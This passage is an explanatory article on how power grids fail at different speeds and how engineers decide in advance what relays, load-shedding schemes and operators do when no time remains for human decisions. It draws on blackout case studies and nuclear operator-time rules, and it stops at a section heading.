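# Human oversight of automatic and AI control in power grids when there is no time to decide

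## How fast does a power grid fail, and who or what responds?

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines and substations that delivers electricity to homes and businesses. Operators in control rooms supervise it around the clock, but some faults are over in less time than a person needs to read an alarm. Automatic devices handle those faults, following instructions that engineers chose beforehand, sometimes years earlier. Human oversight of a grid therefore includes governing those devices as well as watching and steering the system while it runs.

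### Balance, frequency and voltage

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so power stations must produce it as customers use it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into a failure that hit an area of about 50 million people, describes the North American grid as one large machine. That is close to literally true, because turbines in conventional power stations spin heavy rotors, and all the rotors on one grid turn in step. Their shared speed sets the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. It is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe.

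If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the missing energy comes out of the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. A surplus of generation speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. Operators can therefore tell from the frequency alone whether supply matches demand across half a continent.

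Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire, is more local. It depends heavily on reactive power. Motors, transformers and air conditioners need magnetic fields to work, and with alternating current they build up and release those fields many times a second. Reactive power is the energy that moves back and forth as they do. It does no useful work, but voltage drops in an area that has too little of it and rises in an area that has too much. Long transmission lines consume reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explains, heavily loaded lines can carry it only a short way, so each area needs its own sources. Low voltage can damage motors and, in the worst case, lead to a complete voltage collapse. High voltage can break through insulation and cause dangerous arcs.

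### Relays, breakers and control rooms

When lightning strikes a line or a tree touches it, current rushes through an unintended path. This is a short circuit, or fault. A relay measures voltage, current or frequency and signals a circuit breaker to open when a set condition is met. The breaker is a heavy switch that can interrupt very large currents. A line or generator "trips" when its breaker disconnects it. Engineers choose the relay's protection setting (its threshold, delay and logic) in advance.

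Disconnecting a line protects it, but the power it was carrying shifts to neighbouring lines. Electricity spreads over every available path, and operators cannot simply direct it along a route they choose. If the extra load is too much for one of the neighbouring lines, its relay may disconnect it too, which adds still more load to the rest. A sequence in which each disconnection causes the next is called a cascade, and most large blackouts on record include one.

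Control rooms monitor a wider area and respond more slowly. Their computers collect measurements from across the region and send small corrections to generators. Operators change the output of power stations, switch equipment in and out and, as a last resort, disconnect customers. They also prepare for contingencies, which are sudden losses of a line, generator or other element that the grid should survive. Under the North American rules in force in 2003, operators had at most 30 minutes after one such loss to make the grid ready for the next.

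### A ladder of timescales

Grid failures differ enormously in speed, and what responds to them differs accordingly.

| What goes wrong | Typical time | What usually responds |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | Tens of milliseconds to about 150 | Relays and breakers |
| A generator falls out of step | Often decided in a fraction of a second, then plays out over several seconds | Fast clearing of the fault; automatic tripping of generators |
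| Frequency drops after a power station is lost | Seconds | Spinning rotors, generator speed controls, then automatic load shedding |
| Voltage collapses or runs away | Seconds to tens of minutes | Voltage regulators and relays; operators in the slower cases |
| An overloaded line heats and sags | Minutes | Operators, who shift generation |
| Supply and demand drift apart | Minutes to hours | Control-centre software and dispatchers |

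The first device to respond to a fault is a relay, which operates in 16 to 32 milliseconds, according to Mathur's *Thinking fast and slow* (2026), a paper from Siemens's grid-software business. The breaker then needs time to open. For Britain's 400-kilovolt network, the system operator NESO sets a target of 80 milliseconds for cutting off the main source feeding a fault, 140 milliseconds for cutting off all sources, and 500 milliseconds for back-up protection if the first attempt fails. The most common fault-clearing time in Europe is 150 milliseconds, according to *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

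These margins matter because a fault can make nearby generators lose synchronism, or fall out of step with the rest of the grid. During the short circuit, a generator cannot send its full power into the grid, but steam or water keeps driving the turbine, so the rotor speeds up and moves ahead of the others. Once the breakers clear the fault, the grid pulls the rotor back if it has not moved too far. Beyond a certain angle, the pull weakens as the gap grows, and the generator loses synchronism.

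ENTSO-E calculated the limit for a simple test network with one large generator, which stayed in step only if the breakers cleared the fault within 203 milliseconds. The limit fell to 177 milliseconds when the generator was absorbing reactive power, and to 127 when its connection to the wider grid was weak. The last figure is shorter than the common European clearing time, so a relay and breaker working at that pace would have been too late. No operator could react within these limits, but people decide beforehand how to run a generator and how strong to make the grid around it. Engineers usually study this kind of failure over the first 3 to 5 seconds after the disturbance, and over 10 to 20 seconds in very large systems, according to the standard reference on the subject, *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Kundur, Paserba and colleagues, 2004).

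Frequency takes a little longer to fall, because the rotors hold a good deal of energy. In an example NERC gives from western North America, the frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after a large generator was lost. By then the governors had acted. A governor is a speed control on a generator that senses the drop and feeds more energy to the turbine, much like cruise control in a car. Generators disconnect unexpectedly every day somewhere on the North American grids, and governors deal with most of these losses without customers noticing. Governors only stop the fall, so software in the control centre then brings the frequency back to normal over roughly the next one to ten minutes.

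If the governors cannot halt the fall, relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies. This automatic load shedding works within seconds or fractions of a second. It must be this fast because a region that has split from the rest of the grid, with too little generation and too little load shedding, can black out within a few seconds, as Kundur and colleagues describe.

Voltage can collapse within several seconds or over many minutes. In the fast form, a fault lowers the voltage and motors slow down. Slower motors draw more current and more reactive power, which lowers the voltage further, and some of them stall. In the slow form, demand at first falls with the voltage, but then transformers automatically restore the voltage supplied to customers, and thermostats keep heaters running for longer. Demand climbs back towards a level the lines can no longer deliver. The slower pace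 gives operators a chance to intervene, but *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues, 2020), an update of the 2004 reference, points out that a remedy that would have worked earlier can come too late. Voltage can also rise out of control when lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than the grid's equipment can absorb. The update treats this as a rarer danger that had already occurred on a few grids.

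Overheating is slower still. Current warms a line, the metal expands and the line sags towards whatever is underneath. The speed depends on the load, the air temperature and the wind, but operators generally have minutes to turn some generators down and others up. They adjust generators in the same way during ordinary dispatch, when they schedule generation, typically hour by hour, and correct the schedule as demand changes.

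Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through power electronics whose controls act within microseconds to milliseconds. This equipment does not automatically supply energy as the heavy rotor of a conventional generator does, so as it displaces those generators, the frequency changes more quickly after a loss. Hatziargyriou and colleagues add that the same equipment can support the frequency faster than a steam turbine can, if its controls are designed for the job and it has energy available. That helps stability, but it also means that more of the outcome depends on settings and software that someone chose before the disturbance began.

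### Where people can exercise control

The decision cycle is the time people need to notice an event, understand it, choose a response, carry it out and see it take effect. Noticing alone can take seconds because, according to NERC, most control-room systems collect measurements every two to six seconds. A fault that lasts 80 milliseconds can begin and end between two readings. Understanding what has happened takes longer, especially when many alarms arrive together. Deciding what a machine must do unaided starts with comparing the decision cycle with the time an event allows.

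People can still exercise control before and after an event. In advance oversight, they choose protection settings, study possible failures and limit how heavily operators may load the grid. Live oversight is control during the event. In the review afterwards, investigators establish what happened and engineers correct the settings, models or rules that contributed to it.

A French scheme described by ENTSO-E shows how people can oversee an automatic action in advance. One part of the country could lose synchronism if two particular lines tripped while it was exporting a lot of power. An automatic device detects the loss of both lines and trips one or two generators about 100 kilometres away in less than 200 milliseconds, so operators don't have to keep generation there permanently low. Nobody approves the action when it happens, but the device is switched on only when exports exceed a threshold,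 which is recalculated weekly to limit the risk of tripping generators needlessly.

ENTSO-E surveyed European operators for the same 2017 report and found that a department separate from the control room usually carried out the stability studies. Only the Italian operator, Terna, simulated fast events in the control room. In France, a team working office hours prepared the studies, and dispatchers could consult the results at any time. A dispatcher on shift may therefore be relying on a judgement about fast failures that a colleague made weeks earlier.

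The August 10, 1996 blackout in western North America involved failures of oversight before and during the event. Dagle, an engineer at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes the sequence in *What every power system engineer needs to know about August 10, 1996*. A major line tripped at 15:42:03. Five and a half minutes later, another line tripped and generators at McNary, on the Columbia River, began to drop off. The western grid broke apart 75 seconds after that, and customers lost more than 30,000 megawatts of supply.

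By the time the first line tripped, power was flowing in an unusual pattern that nobody had studied, and losing a single line was enough to overload the lines running parallel to it. Several outages had occurred in the preceding hours, but utilities had not fully told one another about them. Dagle suggests that if they had, others might have reduced the load on their lines as a precaution. Live oversight could have helped far more in those hours than in the last 75 seconds.

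Later review found problems that operators could not have seen on the day. The McNary generators had tripped because of an error in their protection, and other generators had given less support than planners assumed. Engineers' computer simulation of the event also failed to reproduce what the instruments had recorded. This last finding is the most troubling for advance oversight, because engineers use such models to decide what the automatic devices should do.

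All the devices described so far are fixed automatic controls. Engineers wrote their rules, and anyone with the documentation can read what will make a relay act. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, so there may be no readable rule to check beforehand. Mathur groups hand-written rules and neural networks together as fast, reflex-like forms of decision. They may well be similar in speed, but engineers have to rely much more on testing to find out what a neural network will do. For both kinds of device, the difficulty for oversight is establishing what control people still have if nobody can intervene during the event.

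## Which decisions cannot wait for a person?

A decision has to be automatic if a person could not make it and carry it out before the grid was past saving. This time-budget test covers the whole decision cycle, from noticing the problem to seeing the response take effect, plus a margin for slower people and more confusing situations.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), which Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, wrote for its inspectors, makes much the same comparison between the time available and the time required. Engineers find the time available by modelling the fault and the plant. They find the time required by analysing the task, simulating it or watching people do it. The operator must finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still do its job, so a slower system leaves less time to think. ONR also advises checking whether a small, foreseeable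 delay would turn success into failure.

### A worked example

A sudden loss of generation is a good case to calculate, because the physics is simple. If nothing responds, the frequency begins to fall at this rate:

rate of fall = f0 × (lost power ÷ system capacity) ÷ (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and H measures inertia, the energy stored in the spinning rotors. H is in seconds. If H is 4, the rotors hold enough energy to supply the grid's full capacity for four seconds.

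Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 5% of its power. The frequency falls by 50 × 0.05 ÷ 8, or 0.31 Hz per second, and in 3.2 seconds it reaches 49 Hz, around the level where European grids begin automatic load shedding. With H = 2, the frequency falls twice as fast and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds.

Calculating from the stored energy gives the same result. A rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so slowing by 2%, from 50 Hz to 49 Hz, releases about 4% of it. With H = 4 seconds, that could supply the whole grid for 0.16 seconds or cover a 5% shortfall for 3.2 seconds.

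In real grids the frequency falls somewhat more slowly, because governors start to respond and some motors draw less power as they slow down. But an operator still can't help in this time. With H = 2, the frequency could fall below 49 Hz between two control-room readings.

In this example, a machine has to act at either level of inertia, but in slower events inertia can determine whether a person has time to act. On the same simplified grid, a shortfall of 0.25% would take 64 seconds to bring the frequency down to 49 Hz with H = 4, and 32 seconds with H = 2. A well-rehearsed operator might do something useful in 64 seconds but probably not in 32. As wind and solar farms replace heavy rotors, some decisions can therefore pass from people to machines without anyone choosing to transfer them.

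Relays and breakers have less time to act too. ENTSO-E warned in 2026 that power electronics also bring new forms of instability, some of which develop faster than those on conventional grids.

### How long do trained operators need?

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how American control rooms handle a threatened overload or voltage problem. Software calculates, typically every five minutes, what would happen if each important line, transformer or generator failed. When it finds a dangerous result, the operator looks for the cause, thinks of a remedy and tests it against the current state of the grid. The operator then checks the remedy against other possible failures and submits it to the regional coordinator for approval. People still carry out most control actions and coordinate by voice, repeating instructions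 back to avoid mistakes.

Experience shortens this process because expert operators tend to recognise a familiar pattern and test the first plausible remedy instead of comparing a long list. For instance, an operator who sees two parallel lines at 70% of their limits can tell at once that losing one would load the other to about 140%. In Anderson and colleagues' example, the software calculated 134.8%. The most serious findings still come with deadlines of 15 to 30 minutes, which are workable largely because the failure has not happened yet.

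During an emergency in Louisiana on 25 May 2025, about 20 minutes passed between finding the problem and ordering a power cut. At 4:00 p.m., MISO, which coordinates the grid across much of the central United States, found that losing one high-voltage line could start a cascade. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to state regulators, the rules required corrective action within 30 minutes. At 4:21, MISO ordered the utility Entergy to disconnect 500 megawatts of customers, though Entergy's log puts the order at 4:20.

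According to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), the company's control centre called MISO at 4:25 about a switching plan that both had expected to solve the problem, and learned that it would not work. Entergy began disconnecting customers at 4:33. Six minutes later it had shed only 75 megawatts, so staff gave up on switching off local circuits and began opening breakers on the high-voltage network. The threatened overload fell below MISO's emergency threshold at 4:53, which was 33 minutes after the order and 53 minutes after MISO had identified the danger.

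Entergy's staff practise load shedding twice a year, but they still needed 13 minutes to begin. The company's explanations call for some caution, because it argues in the same document that it broke no rules and that MISO's order was vague. However, the times Entergy and MISO give for the order differ by only a minute.

Operators can be quicker. A month earlier, also in Louisiana, the neighbouring coordinator SPP told a utility to cut 140 megawatts of load immediately. SPP (2025) said this averted the risk of a cascade that would have cut off about 2,000 megawatts. The utility's operators had only minutes to start, according to the American Public Power Association. In *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, the regional reliability body MRO attributes quick load shedding during the cold weather of February 2021 to drills and training, though operators had considerable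 warning then.

These are individual events, and there is little controlled evidence about grid operators. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that suggests remedies for threatened failures. They measured trust and mental workload as well as performance, but with only one pilot participant. Earlier simulator work at PNNL, an American national laboratory, modelled how expert operators think, mainly to improve training and the evaluation of tools. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how long a typical or slow operator would take in an unfamiliar emergency.

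Alarm rates help to explain why the first minutes after a major upset are difficult for operators. The industrial guide EEMUA 191 recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which is too many for an operator to manage effectively. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives figures for the power industry of 2,000 alarms a day, against a recommended 144, and a peak of 350 in ten minutes, or one every 1.7 seconds. The guidance was written for industrial plants, so it applies only roughly to grid control rooms. Still, an operator who receives alarms at anything like that peak rate will spend much of the available time working out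 which ones matter.

### The nuclear industry's 30 minutes

Nuclear regulators deal with the same problem by assuming that operators will not help at first. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant's safety systems to cope with a fast-developing fault for about 30 minutes without human help, counted from when the operator receives an indication of the fault. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) uses the same figure but counts from the event that causes the fault. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

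The 30 minutes is a design rule, meant to ensure that safety systems are large enough that nobody has to rush. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of the time operators need. It is based on the assumption that mistakes are most likely just after an event begins, when alarms are arriving and operators do not yet understand the situation. ONR accepts that plant owners can argue for less time when the task is simple. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already in control of the load and only has to stop the crane.

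NRC's *Item B-17*, an assessment by the American nuclear regulator, gives rough estimates of how often automatic controls and operators fail. In 1982 the regulator's staff assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in every 10,000 times they are needed, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. The staff called the uncertainties in the analysis very large. The regulator eventually closed the matter without new requirements because it considered that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

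Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded response times and errors for 24 groups of operators from three utilities in ten simulator exercises, to provide data for rules of this kind. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum times that had to pass before a designer could count on an operator's action. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a later conference paper, describes these as simple requirements for early design work, with conservative margins. The society's current standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating and validating the time that particular manual actions need, which is closer to the time-budget test than using one figure for every event.

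Grid operators get no comparable grace period. In Louisiana they were supposed to finish within 30 minutes, which is how long nuclear designers following ONR's rule must allow before assuming that operators have even started to act. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the nuclear rule is for sudden faults that operators must diagnose from scratch, whereas grid operators are often preventing a failure that software has already identified. Even so, the evidence suggests allowing at least several minutes for an unfamiliar problem, and often much longer. A plan that depends on people responding within a minute would need a very simple action, a clear alarm and regular practice.

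### Sorting the decisions

Under this test, machines should clearly make some grid decisions, including disconnecting short circuits, keeping generators in step and shedding load when frequency falls quickly. Machines can make some slower decisions too. Control-centre software corrects small frequency errors because the work is constant and repetitive. Mathur also describes software that isolates a damaged part of the network and restores supply to the rest within minutes.

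People can make decisions that allow enough time and benefit from judgement. They can move generation between places, switch lines and voltage equipment, or postpone maintenance. They can also order load shedding when they fear a failure. Some of these choices involve more than engineering. Entergy, for example, ranks its local circuits each year by how important their customers are to public safety, and tries to disconnect the most critical ones last.

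People also arm or disarm some automatic responses in advance. They can do this with the French generator-tripping scheme because the conditions that make it useful change slowly enough for them to decide when it should be on. Anderson and colleagues mention stability studies that help operators decide when to arm remedial action schemes, which take a planned action when a specified event occurs.

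| Decision | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | About a tenth of a second | Relay |
| Shed load after a sudden 5% loss of generation | 1.6 to 3.2 seconds to 49 Hz in the worked example | Relay |
| Trip generators after two critical lines fail | A fraction of a second | Automatic scheme that people arm beforehand |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Usually minutes | Operators, preferably with an automatic back-up |
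| Shed load to prevent a possible cascade | Usually up to 30 minutes | Operators, with a prepared plan |
| Change the generation schedule | Minutes to hours | Operators and dispatch software |

ONR allows operators to start a safety system early, but says they should not be able to stop one that is responding correctly to a real demand. The same rule would suit armed schemes on a grid. Operators would decide whether to disarm a scheme while conditions are calm, and would leave it alone once an event has begun. The weakness is that a scheme with a wrong setting would also run to completion.

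### Overloads that start slowly

Overloads are harder to classify. Basler Electric, which makes protection equipment, distinguishes overloads that develop quickly and need an automatic response from those that develop slowly enough for a manual one. But a slow overload can become a fast one when the next line trips.

The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, gives the timeline of Italy's blackout. At 03:01 a Swiss line tripped after electricity arced to a tree, and a second line picked up much of its load. The second line could carry the extra current for about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know that. They tried to reconnect the first line at 03:08 and failed. At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, phoned Rome to ask Italy to import 300 megawatts less. Italy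 had done so by 03:21, but the reduction was too small. The second line tripped at 03:25, Italy separated from the European grid about 12 seconds later, and its system collapsed after another two and a half minutes.

The operators took 20 minutes to respond when they had only 15, but half of that time passed before the phone call. If ETRANS had called within the first five minutes, Italy could have acted before the deadline at the same pace. The delay therefore does not show that the decision should have been automatic, though a simple application of the test would suggest it. Italy also had a larger remedy, because its pumped-storage plants were using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill. UCTE concluded that shutting down pumps was the right response. The Electricity Forum reported that ETRANS's chairman maintained his organisation had acted "correctly and quickly enough". That is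 hard to accept, given that its operators did not know the deadline.

People could have made this decision before the second line tripped, if they had known how long they had and prepared the remedy, but not in the 12 seconds after it. An overload like this needs operators to deal with it up to a fixed deadline, and an automatic scheme to shed load if the deadline passes or another line fails. Measures after the blackout included special protection schemes to start load shedding. The 2003 blackout in North America also began slowly, with about an hour of line failures in Ohio before the fast cascade.

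In Louisiana, the operators disconnected customers while the critical line was still in service, because they could not have responded in time if it had tripped. An automatic scheme could, in principle, have shed load only if the line failed. The line did not fail, so nobody would have lost power that afternoon. But an automatic scheme can act by mistake, and engineers would have had to foresee this particular problem. Entergy had no predefined limit there for such a scheme to enforce.

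Voltage control can also require action faster than a person can decide. Before the blackout of April 2025, Spain's operators switched reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. Manual switching works only while voltage rises slowly.

### Is there really no time?

Earlier decisions can cause a shortage of time. On the day of the Louisiana emergency, eight generating units with a combined capacity of 3,867 megawatts were unexpectedly out of service, according to MISO. Another four, with 2,654 megawatts, were down for planned maintenance. A tornado in March had also taken out one of the four major lines into the area. *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), a summary of the official reviews by the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, puts the unavailable share of local generation at 50%. Entergy acknowledges that two of its plants then on planned maintenance could have prevented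 or reduced the load shedding. Three days before the emergency, the company had written to MISO about possible overloads.

Poor preparation used up more of the time. MISO's order named two areas but no substations, and another utility controlled the load in one of those areas. In the other, Entergy's load-shedding software did not have 500 megawatts of load set up to disconnect. The two organisations' computer models gave different results on whether the switching plan would work, and Entergy learned this only after the order to shed load. MISO also allows itself up to 15 minutes, half the usual 30-minute limit, to study a suspected danger of this kind. With a clearer order and a plan ready, the same people could probably have finished well within 30 minutes.

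Better tools help much less with events that last seconds. NASPI, a North American group that promotes high-speed grid measurement, points to displays that let operators see events within fractions of a second. These speed up detection, but operators in the worked example would still have about three seconds to diagnose the problem, decide and act. A wider safety margin would also leave too little time for most human decisions. If the grid lost 1% of its power instead of 5%, with H = 4, the frequency would take 16 seconds to reach 49 Hz, which would give automatic devices more time to act.

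The objection is therefore strongest when the time available is measured in minutes. Anyone who proposes to automate such a decision should state how long the event allows, how long people need, and what both figures assume about equipment out of service and the tools in the control room. A clearer procedure may then prove to be enough. ONR tells plant owners who cannot justify relying on an operator to change the design of the plant or the way they run it. Grid companies can similarly gain time by keeping more generation available or loading their lines less heavily, although their customers will usually pay for it.

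## How do engineers decide in advance what a relay will do?

If a machine must act on its own, someone has to decide in advance exactly what will trigger it. In a relay, that decision is stored as a protection setting. An engineer works out the setting, a technician loads it into the relay, and the relay applies it to every measurement until someone changes it.

### How a distance relay works

Many high-voltage lines have distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is. The relay measures the voltage and current at its end of the line and divides voltage by current to get an impedance, in ohms. In normal operation the impedance is large, because the current passes through customers' equipment. During a short circuit, the current flows through little more than the wire between the relay and the fault, so the impedance drops to roughly that of the wire. Each kilometre of wire adds a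 known impedance, so the relay can use the total to estimate the distance to the fault.

For example, a 400-kilovolt line might run 100 kilometres from substation A to substation B, with an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre, or 30 ohms in all. On an ordinary day the relay at A might measure 231 kilovolts between one wire and the ground and a current of 1 kiloampere. Dividing the voltage by the current gives 231 ohms. If a fault lowers the voltage to 90 kilovolts and raises the current to 5 kiloamperes, the relay calculates 18 ohms, which means the fault is about 60 kilometres away. The relay also compares the timing of the voltage and current waves, which shows whether the fault is on the line ahead or somewhere behind.

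A second line of the same length continues from B to C and has its own relay at B. Engineers might give the relay at A these three zones:

| Zone | Reach | Distance from A | Delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 ohms (80% of the line) | 80 km | None | Clear faults on most of line A–B |
| 2 | 37.5 ohms (125% of the line) | 125 km | 0.4 seconds | Clear faults near B; back up the start of line B–C |
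| 3 | 72 ohms (120% of both lines) | 240 km | 1 second | Back up the whole of line B–C |

Engineers set zone 1 to stop short of B because no measurement is exact. *Grouped Protection Elements*, a chapter of a GE relay manual, recommends a reach of 80% to 90% of the line. The margin covers errors in the relay, in the instruments that feed it and in the figure for the line's impedance. If an engineer set zone 1 to the full 30 ohms and the relay read 5% low, it could trip for a fault beyond B. A fault 3 kilometres past B has a true impedance of 30.9 ohms, but the relay would measure 29.4 and trip at once. The relay at B would trip at the same moment, so the grid would lose two lines instead of one. *Settings Considerations for Distance Elements in Line Protection Applications* (Kasztenny, 2021) calls zone 1 an "underreaching" element for this reason.

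The delays make the breaker nearest the fault act first. If a fault occurs 10 kilometres beyond B, the relay at B measures 3 ohms and trips immediately. The relay at A measures 33 ohms, which falls in zone 2, and starts its 0.4-second timer. Normally the breaker at B clears the fault long before the timer runs out, and the relay at A resets. If the breaker at B fails to open, the relay at A trips, which clears the fault but also disconnects line A–B. *Application of Settings*, from another GE manual, explains that the zone 2 delay must be long enough for the next line's protection to clear a nearby fault, including the time its breaker takes to open. For a fault 60 kilometres beyond B, the relay at A measures 48 ohms, so it would provide backup only through zone 3, after one second.

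This arrangement needs no communication between substations, but it is slow for some faults. If the fault is 95 kilometres from A, the relay at the B end of the line trips at once, but current keeps flowing into the fault from A for 0.4 seconds. That can be too long for a nearby generator, and is about twice the limit in ENTSO-E's test network. Engineers therefore often connect the two relays on important lines by a communication channel, so that the relay at A can trip without waiting.

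The simple division is also accurate only if all the current reaching the fault comes through A. If other lines bring an equal current into B, the relay at A measures 36 ohms instead of 33 for a fault 10 kilometres beyond B, and 42 ohms for one 20 kilometres beyond, which is outside zone 2. *Application of Settings*, in the manual for GE's D60 relay, advises engineers to allow for this when they set the longest zones. But a longer reach also makes a relay more likely to mistake very heavy load for a distant fault, as happened in 2003. The North American standard PRC-023-6 now limits how sensitive engineers may make relays to load.

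So each number in the table is a judgement, and an engineer could also have defended an 85% reach for zone 1 or a slightly different delay.

### Acting when needed, and only then

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) defines two qualities that engineers want from protection: dependability, the certainty that a device will operate when required, and security, the certainty that it will not operate when it shouldn't. Security in this sense does not refer to cybersecurity. With a single relay, a change that improves one quality usually harms the other. Extending zone 1 from 80% to 90% of the line clears more faults without delay, but it also leaves less room for error before the relay trips for a fault on the next line.

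Whether a missed fault or a needless trip is worse depends on the state of the grid. A fault that no breaker clears can destroy equipment and throw generators out of step, whereas a needless trip usually disconnects only one line, and operators run the grid so that it can survive losing one. Under normal conditions, it makes sense to favour dependability. When lines are heavily loaded or several are already out of service, a needless trip could start a cascade. Some relays store several groups of settings for different conditions, but a relay with one fixed setting responds the same way in all of them.

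Adding relays can reduce the chance of error. Suppose each relay has a 1% chance of failing to trip for a real fault and a 1% chance of tripping falsely, and that the relays err independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to trip | Chance of tripping falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either may trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
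| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If either of two relays may trip the breaker, protection fails only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. But a false trip by either one is enough to open the breaker, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99². Requiring both to agree reverses the two figures. With three relays and a majority vote, a mistake needs two or three relays to be wrong together:

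3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

That is more than thirty times better than one relay on both counts, but it requires buying and maintaining three relays. NERC accepts voting as a way to prevent a scheme from operating by mistake.

The calculation depends heavily on the relays failing independently. If an engineer calculates the wrong reach and a technician copies it to all three relays, they will all respond incorrectly to the same fault, and voting will not correct the error. Even a small shared risk can make up most of the total. Suppose that, of each relay's 1% chance of failing to trip, 0.1 percentage points come from an error in the common setting and the other 0.9 from independent causes. Voting reduces the independent part to about 0.02% but leaves the shared 0.1% unchanged. The total is about 0.12%, four times the figure in the table. If the whole 1% came from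 the shared setting, three relays would fail to trip as often as one.

The McNary generators were lost in this way in 1996, when an error in their protection caused one unit after another to disconnect. Companies can reduce the risk by using relays from different manufacturers or having two engineers calculate the settings separately. Neither precaution helps if both engineers start from the same inaccurate model of the grid.

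North American planning rules focus more on shared hardware. Hargrave (2026), in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*, lists the components that planners must treat as potential single points of failure: a relay without an equivalent alternative, a communication system, a battery supply and the wiring that carries the trip signal to the breaker, with exceptions for some equipment that a control centre monitors. Planners could use this list to find relays that are not really independent because they share a battery, but not to find relays that have the same incorrect setting.

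### Choosing who loses power

In automatic load shedding, the settings also determine which customers are cut off. Engineers choose a series of frequencies and assign a block of load to each. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* describes such programmes as a last resort for preserving the system.

The EU's network code on emergency and restoration, Regulation 2017/2196, sets the basic requirements for load shedding in continental Europe. Shedding must start at 49 Hz with 5% of a country's load and reach about 45% by 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. A country could meet these requirements by shedding 5% at 49.0 Hz and a further 8% at each of 48.8, 48.6, 48.4, 48.2 and 48.0 Hz.

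Suppose the 50 Hz grid from the earlier example, with H = 4, loses 20% of its generation. The frequency falls by 1.25 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. Shedding the first block of load then reduces the shortfall to 15%. About 0.2 seconds later the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, and shedding the second block reduces the shortfall to 7%. The third block is shed at 48.6 Hz, roughly half a second later. The grid has now shed 21%, slightly more than it lost, so the frequency stops falling and begins to recover about 1.5 seconds after the loss.

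Real relays and breakers take perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to disconnect each block of load, while the frequency keeps falling. With half the inertia, the first two steps would be only about 0.1 seconds apart, so the relays could shed the second block before the first cut had taken effect. Shedding too much load is also dangerous, because the surplus generation raises the frequency and can make generators trip. When the frequency falls fast, the European code therefore rules out deliberate delays beyond the time the equipment needs.

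Engineers choose which circuits to disconnect partly on grounds of fairness and public safety. They try to leave out circuits that serve hospitals or equipment the grid depends on, such as the pumps and compressors that supply gas to power stations. They also have to consider the time of day, because a suburb with many solar panels may be a large load in the evening but a net supplier at noon, when disconnecting it would make the shortage worse. The European code requires companies to minimise the generation they disconnect, but a fixed list of circuits that meets this requirement at night may not meet it at midday.

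In North America, a planning coordinator, which studies the future needs of a wide area, designs the programme under the standard PRC-006-5. The design must cope with a shortfall of up to 25% of load in any part of the grid that might split off, and the coordinator must reassess it at least every five years. Utilities must install the relays and provide the load to be disconnected. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approves the standard, but the standard does not require a regulator to approve the list of circuits. In the EU, each national transmission company designs the scheme as part of a defence plan, consults distributors, large users and neighbours, and notifies its regulator. In both systems, engineers make most of the decisions about who will be disconnected, and customers in the first block may never know they are in it.

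The North American emergency standard EOP-011-4 requires plans to minimise the overlap between circuits marked for shedding and loads that are critical to the grid. According to Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, this requirement has applied to manual shedding since October 2024 but will not apply to automatic shedding until April 2027.

The western programme has also needed corrections. WECC's *Underfrequency Load Shedding Corrective Action Plan* (2025) names utilities from Seattle to Tucson. A year later, Crane's *Notice of Ballot Pool Formation and Ballot for project WECC-0157* (2026) reported that the western version of PRC-006-5 had accidentally omitted the wording that allows corrective action plans. The region's members approved a correction in April 2026 without a dissenting vote (Crane, *Notice of Ballot Results*, 2026).

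### Arming a remedial action scheme

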